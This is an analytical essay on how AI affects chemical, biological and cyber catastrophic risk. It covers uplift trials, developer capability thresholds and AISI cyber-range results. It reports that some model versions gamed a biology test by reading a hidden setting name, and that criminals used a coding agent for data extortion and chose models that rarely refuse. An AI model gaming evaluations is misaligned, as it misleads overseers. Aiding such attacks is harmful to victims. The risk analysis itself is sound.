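Bostrom's test depends on what the software would let other people do, which the four quantities used earlier can help assess.

The case falls short most clearly on deaths per success ($D$). A chemical agent does not spread from person to person as an infection does. Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack killed thirteen people, and at that toll it would take about 92 million attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold. The attack was a poor one by military standards, but if a competent attacker killed a thousand times as many people, it would still take about 92,000 attacks. A more toxic molecule could raise $D$ somewhat, but not by enough to matter here, because the number of people who receive a dose depends mostly on how the attacker spreads the agent.

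Even with a modest $D$, the case could qualify if enough people were able to attack. The design step is easy. The software resembled freely available open-source programs, and Scientific American reported that the company ran it on a 2015 Mac. But $N$ is the number of people who can carry out the whole attack, and a list of chemical structures adds a person to that number only if the list was all they lacked.

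Nor does the model make anybody more willing, so the willing share, $r$, stays where it was, apart from the small possibility that publicity gives someone the idea. That leaves $q$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, which we can split into the steps an attacker has to complete:

$$q = q_{\text{design}} \times q_{\text{materials}} \times q_{\text{making}} \times q_{\text{release}}$$

Each factor is the chance of completing one step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Anyone can look up the name of a nerve agent, and the researchers identified VX and the other known agents on their list by checking public databases. So $q_{\text{design}}$ was already close to 1 before AI and cannot rise much further. If each of the other three steps had a 10 per cent chance of success (an illustrative figure), an attempt would succeed about one time in a thousand, however good the design software became.

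The rediscovery of VX gave nobody any uplift, because other tools already supply its structure. Only the new molecules could provide uplift, and only if one of them made a later step easier.

### How far design was ever the obstacle

The OPCW group's account of the history supports this view. The group thinks illicit production was held back by the need for tacit knowledge, which chemists build up by troubleshooting and scaling up reactions, and by the difficulty of obtaining ingredients and specialised equipment. It does not list a shortage of ideas for poisons among the obstacles.

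The most thorough criticism of the 2022 paper is *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a blog post published about a month later. Von Csefalvay agreed that drug-design tools are open to misuse, but said that practically everybody in the field already knew this. He wrote that any program that can search for low toxicity can search for high toxicity, in a few hours and for about $100 of rented computing. He doubted that the results would ever matter outside a computer, because no model could reliably judge whether a molecule could be made at reasonable cost, and many promising drug candidates fail for that reason. A weapon also has to meet requirements that a toxicity score doesn't measure, such as being stable enough to store and use, and weapon designers have sometimes preferred a less lethal agent for practical reasons.

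He also argued that nobody needs a new nerve agent. VX is lethal enough, a known agent makes it easier to deny responsibility, and the existing antidotes would work just as well against a new agent that acts on the body the same way. I find this persuasive for nerve agents, but he admits it is weaker for other kinds of agent, which have more specific targets in the body and so need more specific antidotes.

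Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. But Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins, thought the software's speed could still hasten the development of lethal weapons. Ekins mentions follow-up articles in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by the scientists Sadasivan Shankar and Richard Zare, and by Marc-Michael Blum.

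Paul Rosenzweig, a lawyer and former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, put the case for alarm most strongly in *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2022). He accepted that synthesis is not trivial, but argued that the whole point of AI in drug development is to direct chemists towards molecules they can readily make, and that companies make such molecules all the time. He saw no reason to think that making poisons this way would be any less feasible.

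This is true of pharmaceutical companies, which have trained chemists, equipped laboratories and suppliers who will sell to them. It is much less true of a cult or a lone poisoner, whose purchases may attract attention and who cannot hire openly. A drug company's work is also mostly finished once the molecule exists and proves safe and effective, but an attacker still has to handle something that could kill him and then spread it. Rosenzweig's argument bears on $q_{\text{making}}$ mainly for people who already have a laboratory.

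The disagreement is about whether AI could change the other steps. Von Csefalvay conceded that bad actors would be interested in an agent that could be made without controlled ingredients or that the usual methods would not detect, but he said the models of 2022 did not help with either. Ekins, who co-wrote the original paper, reported in 2024 that all the compounds on its list fall within the treaty's schedules, which are its lists of chemicals for declaration and inspection. That supports von Csefalvay on control, at least for those compounds. The treaty also bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, but that ban is harder to enforce against someone whose purchases look ordinary.

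Four years later, the OPCW group is more worried than von Csefalvay was. It warns that thousands of chemicals similar to known agents may be about as lethal but fall outside present controls, and it wants the OPCW to use AI to find such gaps before anyone else does. It also says that synthesis-planning software can lower technical barriers and save time. Its larger concern is automated laboratories, which customers may be able to operate over the internet without touching a chemical. The group cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering such remote laboratories, commonly to biotechnology and pharmaceutical customers. If a laboratory accepted an order without checking who had placed it, the customer would need much less skill, and inspectors who monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of the activity.

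That would raise both $q_{\text{making}}$ and $N$, and it is the development that could change the verdict on ease. Even so, I don't think it would turn chemical weapons into a Type-1 vulnerability, because $D$ would stay low and the attacker would still have to obtain the product and release it. The OPCW group says that most automated laboratories are still in advanced research settings, and the operators of remote ones can refuse a customer. One review the group cites concluded that the safety and security problems are manageable if people deal with them early.

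### What the authors and the treaty bodies did next

In the 2022 paper, the researchers promised to restrict access to any models the company offered to outsiders, or to put them behind an interface that controls what users can do. They also suggested a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes, and better ethical training for science and computing students.

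They published two longer follow-ups in 2023. *Preventing AI from Creating Biochemical Threats* makes ten recommendations, including waiting lists for access, keeping a human in the loop, disclosing possible misuse in publications, and regulating software. *AI in Drug Discovery: A Wake-up Call* returned to the experiment. Ekins says the follow-up work compared the episode with the way scientists responded before and after the Manhattan Project. He also notes that earlier controversies over research that others could misuse, such as the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus, all involved physically making something. The experiment did not, which makes its claim to novelty fair but is also the critics' main complaint.

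Von Csefalvay thought the proposed controls would impede honest research without stopping a determined adversary, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said regulation might be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help produce a weapon. Ekins seems to have some sympathy with von Csefalvay's worry, since he asked at the end of his later talk whether restrictions on AI might become part of a broader attack on science. He was still presenting the ten recommendations in 2024, with the addition "Self regulation, anyone?", which may mean that few people had adopted them.

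The treaty bodies took an interest quickly, and their concern has grown. The OPCW's programme began with a conference in Morocco in October 2024, which also stressed that developing countries should share in AI's benefits, and led to an expert group that started work in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). At a workshop in Shanghai that June, Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, spoke of both the risk of misuse by non-state actors and gains in industrial efficiency and safety (DGE Europe, *Shanghai convened experts on AI and chemical safety*). In its March 2026 report, the expert group cites the 2022 experiment as evidence that AI can reduce the expertise needed to identify dangerous molecules. The group asks the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning syntheses, with special attention to those that do not check their users. It accepts that the OPCW has no mandate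 to govern the misuse of AI, so for now the OPCW can mostly watch, advise and persuade.

Governments have worried more about other governments. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain said AI could "change the nature and prevalence of the threat", but it named Russia as the gravest danger to the convention. Its examples included the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Britain, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, and the use of riot-control agents against Ukrainian forces. Those chemicals were already known, and the people using them had a state to supply the materials and chemists.

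## AI help with biological weapons, for novices and for trained teams

Unlike nerve agents, some biological agents spread between people, so a single release could kill people the attacker never came near. A biological weapon could therefore in principle meet Bostrom's test. His "bio-doom" scenario combines a fairly easy task with an enormous death toll. AI could make an attack fairly easy without making it that deadly, or the reverse.

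Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, introduced this distinction for AI tools. Starting from the 2022 chemical design experiment, he separates two kinds of system. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from text, and he expects them mainly to make existing knowledge available to more people. Biological design tools learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins and other biological agents. He expects them mainly to increase the worst harm that already skilled people could do.

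### Lower skill and higher harm

Sandbrink argues that a chatbot might help a beginner more than a search engine would, because it can combine many sources, explain them at the right level, and raise points the user did not know to ask about. He thinks not knowing what to ask may have contributed to the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. Its chief scientist had a doctorate in virology but reportedly misunderstood something basic about the agent he was trying to produce. Sandbrink acknowledges that the programme failed for other reasons too.

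Later AI systems might help work out why an experiment failed. Eventually they might run laboratory robots and divide up a project, so that a few people could do work that used to take many. That matters because large teams are hard to coordinate in secret, a difficulty that limited the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes.

Tacit knowledge is the least understood obstacle. Sandbrink doubts that an AI assistant can do much about muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette. He thinks it could help with unwritten tricks that somebody could put into words, and with problems that normally need several specialists. This help would raise both $N$, the number of people able to attack, and $q$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, in the earlier formula. He also points out that more people may try if they merely believe AI has made the work achievable, and that one of them may succeed.

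Design tools could raise $D$, the number of deaths per success. Sandbrink cites a hypothesis that natural pathogens face a trade-off between how easily they spread and how much harm they do. If so, a designer who escaped the trade-off could make a pathogen worse than any natural one. He calls terrorism with such a pathogen a low-probability scenario, because very few people have the motive and the design would still take skill, time and money. In 2023 the tools could design only relatively simple proteins, but their number has grown quickly. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

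Sandbrink considers four cases: neither kind of AI tool, language models only, design tools only, and both. He gives no figures, but invented ones show how the two effects interact. Suppose that one capable person in a million is willing to attack, which is Bostrom's value for $r$, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. Suppose also that 100,000 specialists could carry out an attack today and that wider access would raise this to 100 million people. A known agent kills 10 million people per success in this example, and a newly designed one kills 1.2 billion, which is Bostrom's threshold.

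| | People able to attack | Expected attackers | Expected deaths | Chance of devastation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 100,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | almost nil |
| Wider access only | 100 million | 100 | 100 million | almost nil |
| Higher harm only | 100,000 | 0.1 | 12 million | about 1 per cent |
| Both effects | 100 million | 100 | at least 1.2 billion | over 99.9 per cent |

Wider access alone would produce about ten successful attacks, a historic catastrophe, but it would take 120 to reach the threshold for devastation. If attacks only became more harmful, the chance of devastation would be small, because there is probably no specialist willing to carry one out. Only both changes together make devastation extremely likely, as Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability requires.

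The ranking of the two middle rows also depends on the measure. Wider access causes more expected deaths, while higher harm is more likely to cause devastation. Two people who accept every number in the table could therefore disagree about which to prevent first, if one wants to save the most lives on average and the other wants to protect civilization as a whole.

The result depends most on how deadly the worst known agents are. If one of them could kill 100 million people per release, ten successful attacks would kill a billion, and wider access alone would be nearly enough to cause deaths on that scale. If attacks need teams, as Kallenborn and Ackerman argue, 100 willing individuals would make far fewer than 100 attempts.

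An intent-based classification puts every row in the same category, because a lone beginner who copies a known pathogen and an expert team that designs a new one are both misusing AI.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

The best evidence on wider access comes from a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

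The participants worked independently for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but the staff taught them only safety rules and how to use language models in general. They had to work out which materials to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

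The language-model group could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference is far from statistically significant.

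The trial is also weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them, but the work proved much harder than their experts and pilot tests had suggested. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how AI models handle dangerous biological requests, expresses the same reservation.

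Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances, though the probability of some benefit was about 85 per cent. The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32.

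The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner.

The models helped much less with assembling DNA, where participants needed them to analyse sequences and choose materials. People using the models made their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones no more often because the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with and without language models both rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with the models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

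This pattern does not quite match what Sandbrink expected. Growing cells takes manual skill and a trained eye, but beginners managed it far more often than Hong and colleagues had predicted, and the models helped most with this task. Assembling DNA depends more on knowledge that can be put into words, which Sandbrink thought AI could supply, but the 2025 models made too many mistakes at it.

In an earlier example, each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts was about 40 per cent. Multiplying the 5 per cent by 1.42 raises the chance of at least one success to about 52 per cent, and multiplying it by 2.62 raises it to about 75 per cent. But a real attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory, join the steps together and release the agent. Hong and colleagues tested none of this, so their success rates are not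 estimates of $q$ for a real attack.

They also did not measure $N$ directly. They recruited and paid their participants, whereas most people outside the trial would never start. But participants with language models were more likely to begin the tasks. If that holds elsewhere, AI could increase the number of people who try even when it adds little to each person's chance of finishing.

### What the trial shows about later models

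The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues say its results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the later part of the study, and the leading models of 2026 came out after it ended. Tools built on language models have also improved, and people have become better at using them.

The models in the trial already beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge, yet they gave novices modest help at most, so a newer model's higher score on a similar test in 2026 is poor evidence that novices have become much more capable. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners, unlike experts, often cannot recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

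But some of the mistakes that held people back in 2025 came from the models, and better models may not make them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which scientists with doctorates wrote questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong, based on unpublished protocols they had used themselves. Astra answered 48.4 per cent correctly, while the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4 per cent. A novice who relied on Astra would probably get fewer wrong answers than Hong's participants did. No published trial shows how many more novices would finish the work.

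Software may also remove the need for a skilled user. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) on three kinds of computer-based biology task, and every agent outscored the median expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, a robot running scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini assembled DNA as intended. Hong's participants could also use o4-mini, but they had to ask it the right questions and do the physical work themselves.

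Studies that use computer tasks have found much larger gains for novices. In one, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, 2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Earlier studies had found no uplift. The factor of four on computer tasks is compatible with the factor of 1.4 in the laboratory, because computer tasks leave out the physical work where most of Hong's participants failed.

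Newer trials with people are small and have not included laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices wrote plans for a hypothetical biological attack with help from either Reflection's model, Beam, or Kimi K3, an open-weight model from another company. Assessors marked the plans against 14 indicators of what a successful protocol would need, but nobody tried the plans out. Because the sample was small and one result was a large outlier, Reflection concluded only that neither model offers novices material uplift.

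That conclusion seems too strong. Comparing two models can show whether releasing the new one makes matters worse, which was the trial's purpose, but not how much either model improves on a search engine. A small sample with an outlier would also miss quite large effects. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Few developers had run any such trial a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), a table covering seven companies, listed one only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without help from a version of Claude that had no safeguards. OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was investing in laboratory studies of novices working on harmless substitute tasks. As of late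 2026, Hong and colleagues' trial with mid-2025 models is the only large public laboratory result.

### How developers define dangerous capability

AI companies have had to set safety rules without waiting for better trials. Anthropic and OpenAI publish capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they promise stronger precautions. Both companies define these thresholds by who the model could help and what that person could make.

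Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns help for well-resourced teams with novel weapons. These thresholds closely match Sandbrink's distinction, since CB-1 is mostly about widening access and CB-2 about increasing the worst harm that weapons could cause.

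In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the corresponding levels are High and Critical. A model is High if it meaningfully helps "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. Its help is measured against the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots, so a model can be High even if its competitors are just as helpful. The trial of Beam against Kimi K3 would therefore do little to show whether either model is High.

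A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the worst agents on the US government's list. It also reaches that level if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or novel threat from start to finish without human intervention.

The automation route is partly about access. A machine that could make a known agent with no human help would leave $D$ unchanged but could raise $N$ enormously, since its user would need no skill. OpenAI treats this as seriously as helping an expert invent something new, which is reasonable if few other barriers remain. The automation route would also cover the last row of the table, in which people with little skill obtain a new kind of weapon.

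The levels don't cover a team of experts that uses AI to make a known weapon faster or more reliably. CB-1 and High concern people with basic training, while CB-2 and Critical concern new weapons or, at OpenAI, full automation. This gap may rarely matter, because a model good enough to help experts this way may well have passed the novice threshold already. The example safety policy from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers both effects in a single definition of hazardous capability, which is either enabling people without the relevant expertise to obtain such a weapon or helping experts develop one of the highest severity.

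The definition of a novice implies a large group, but neither company's thresholds depend on how many people a model would equip or how many of them would want to attack. The companies' standard of harm is also much lower than Bostrom's. OpenAI counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people as "severe harm". It says that a Critical biological threat could cause millions of deaths, but even 5 million deaths per attack would be only one 240th of Bostrom's figure. The lower standard is sensible because companies have good reason to prevent disasters that civilization would survive, but it means a model could reach Critical without creating a Type-1 vulnerability.

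One of OpenAI's criteria resembles Bostrom's concern with access. OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that the same outcome was not already possible at that scale, for that kind of actor or at that cost. A weapon that only states can build now would count as a new risk if a small group became able to build it.

OpenAI also prioritizes biology over chemistry in its testing because biological threats are potentially more severe, which is a judgement about $D$ rather than intent.

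### Whether the latest models have crossed the thresholds

The novice thresholds came first. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that in internal tests the model had been better than its predecessors at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. Less than a year later, it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, while putting the risk of catastrophe at "very low but not negligible", according to *CB Threat Models*. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model, with the same protections as Opus 5.

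These decisions do not contradict the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues could not rule out that AI help more than doubled the chance of success at a typical task, and a company that waited for clear proof of uplift could not yet get it from any published trial of 2026 models. Treating a model as CB-1 is partly a decision about who should bear the risk while the evidence is uncertain.

Evidence that AI helps trained people came earlier and has been stronger than evidence that it helps novices. When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it reported that the model was significantly more useful than Google for trained experts planning an attack but could not meaningfully help novices. The blog Planned Obsolescence disputed the claim about novices, arguing that OpenAI's test results did not clearly establish it.

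By June 2026 Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, its upper threshold, but it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. The judgement depended partly on a recent change in the threshold's wording. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold formerly concerned help to moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Under the new wording, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

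Anthropic calls this a clarification. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it as a rewritten threshold, in which "functionally substitute" replaced "significantly help". This looks like more than a clarification, because a model that significantly helps an expert without replacing one could have met the old wording but would not meet the new one. It is not certain that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, though, since that also specified a novel weapon and a moderately resourced team.

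The change matters for $D$ because substitution is a demanding standard. Designing a new pathogen is probably a long chain of difficult steps, and an assistant that speeds up each one could greatly raise a good team's chance of success without being able to replace its best member. The argument for substitution is about $N$. World-leading specialists are scarce, and very few of them want to kill anybody. A hostile group still has to recruit one if a model can only assist specialists, but not if it can replace them, and the difficulty of recruiting them has probably done much to keep $N$ small. Neither wording is adequate by itself, and a company could reasonably track both.

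These verdicts rely heavily on human judgement. MCNAIR's independent *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examined Anthropic's decision that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either. Most of the case for that decision depended on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model and judged its strategic judgement, ideas and technical advice inadequate. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, several models earlier. Human exercises can reveal weaknesses that a benchmark would miss, but they are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat.

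OpenAI relies more on automated tests at this level. For Astra, which it released in September 2026 as its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, it used four tests in which a model predicts the results of biological experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. On two of them, the threshold was 0.60. Astra scored 0.40 on predicting the effects of changes to a human protein, up from 0.30 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 0.528 on a test related to gene-therapy research, almost the same as Sol's 0.529.

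The marks are uncertain. OpenAI calls them preliminary and set three of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an earlier test after finding that some development versions of the model had used the name of a hidden setting to infer how many right answers each question had. All the tests are proxies, since OpenAI does not ask the model to design and make a pathogen. Astra's failure on them is decent evidence that it cannot reliably do harder design work, but a better score would not prove that it could.

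SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra for OpenAI. Astra had the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two versions of a virology test, but did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of knowledge about human pathogens and clearly worse on another. It was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could design usable proteins within the set time and computing limits. So language models are beginning to do work that Sandbrink assigned to specialised tools, as he predicted they might. If that continues, one system will both lower the skill an attack requires and raise the harm the attack can do.

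OpenAI's levels may soon change. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising its framework after a cybersecurity incident. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version.

### Accidents and states

The intent test misses part of the risk from a higher ceiling of harm, because that risk does not depend on a malicious user. Sandbrink notes that somebody could release a designed pathogen by accident as well as on purpose. If a well-meaning laboratory used AI to make a dangerous virus for vaccine research and let it escape, Anderljung and Hazell would not call that misuse. Bostrom would probably classify the danger as Type-0. Wider access could also add to the risk of accidents, since beginners are presumably more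 likely to have them, but the damage could not exceed what the known agents can do.

Governments might find biological weapons more attractive if design tools made them more predictable and easier to aim at one region or population. Sandbrink points out that the United States left its 1960s biological weapons out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. Iraq never used its own, probably because it was unsure they would work and feared retaliation.

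A weapon like this could be less dangerous to the world because its effects would be easier to contain. But it would appeal to governments that simply want to win a war with acceptable losses, which makes it closer to a Type-2a vulnerability than to Type-1. Restricting access to a few trained and trusted institutions would do little to reduce this risk, since a government's weapons laboratory might be one of them.

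## AI tools for cyberattack in many hands

Most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial got stuck on laboratory work, but breaking into a computer network involves almost no physical work. An attacker needs no controlled materials, and an AI agent with a computer can carry out many of the steps itself instead of explaining them to a person. The ability to attack computers is therefore probably spreading faster than any other dangerous ability that AI affects. Far more people are willing to commit a cyberattack than a biological attack, though a typical cyberattack does far less harm.

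### Criminals working alone or in small groups

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then threatened to publish it. The victims included health-care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal let Claude choose which data to take, estimate from stolen financial records how much each victim could pay, and draft the threats. Anthropic reported that some demands exceeded $500,000, while The Japan Times (2025) gave a range of $75,000 to $500,000. The victims' losses may have been much lower than the demands, or higher with clean-up costs included.

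Anthropic also found someone with only basic coding skills selling ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller charged other criminals $400 to $1,200, and Anthropic thought the seller could not have built the ransomware's core parts without Claude. Uplift to one person led to diffusion, because the buyers did not need to use AI themselves.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes the latest comparable case. Anthropic suspects that the criminals were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Others took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment-card records, and reached airline systems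 that held tens of millions of passenger records. Separately, a Russian-speaking criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, and a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

All of this is misuse on any of the definitions discussed earlier, but it is less certain how much of it AI caused. Anthropic says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones, and it judged uplift from the attacker activity it saw, without a comparison group like the one in Hong's trial. ShinyHunters was also carrying out large thefts before these cases. There is better evidence that AI has widened the pool of capable attackers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separated low-risk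 from high-risk attackers, and that risk depended instead on how well they organised the work AI did for them.

### What the tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures cyber ability in two ways. The first uses short, self-contained tasks, for which AISI has timed or estimated how long a human expert would need. AISI then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes.

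If that length doubles every $d$ months, it grows after $t$ months from $h_0$ to

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time $d$ at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Task length would nearly triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a new one. The test suite contained only six tasks of eight hours or more, and both models solved almost all of them, which left little room to measure stronger performance.

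AISI's second method is to have a model attack a simulated network from start to finish. In one simulation, The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, as Computing reported in *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and by May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. But the network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately built a route through it.

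AISI then spent five months building a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. In December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both of these OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

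The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there was no human security team, and a set-up error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. But AISI thought the models could do better with a larger budget or a human partner, and it called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post that The Jakarta Post quoted in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker (uplift).

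Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggested the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He also said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

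OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026 and limited access to its full cyber features. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI's test comes close to the second criterion, since the models received one objective and worked out the route themselves. The test is useful outside support for OpenAI's rating, although its target was simulated.

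### How long the best models keep their lead

The time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed (proprietary) models roughly measures how soon people can use an ability without the developers' supervision. In July 2026, AISI estimated this delay at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model AISI tested, matched closed models that were 4 months older on the short tasks and one that was nearly 7 months older on The Last Ones.

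Writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Barry reached a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3, a later model in the same family, scored as high on Epoch's cyber index as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, an open-weight model that trails the best model by 4 to 7 months can handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long. That proportion stays roughly constant while the open models keep improving. If the same delay applied to Zero Energy, an open-weight model would solve it between January and April 2027, four to seven months after GPT-6 Astra's release. This projection rests on a short record, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the jumps that closed models made in the spring of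 2026.

The delay also depends on what counts as catching up. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI just before the planned release of its weights in July. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, only three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. But on average it reached step 17, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test of 41 real software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the leading models achieved in about half the cases. An attacker who can keep trying would care most about the first success, while one who has to avoid detection would care more about reliability.

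Ordinary criminals may already have AI tools for cyberattack. ABC News, in *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026), reported an FBI warning about ARTEX, a freely available program that directs AI models through the stages of a break-in. ARTEX contains no model of its own, so its users connect one. The Vanguard USA, in *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, reported the FBI's finding that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, because they were cheap, capable enough and rarely refused requests. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, ARTEX users took personal information on about 67,000 people.

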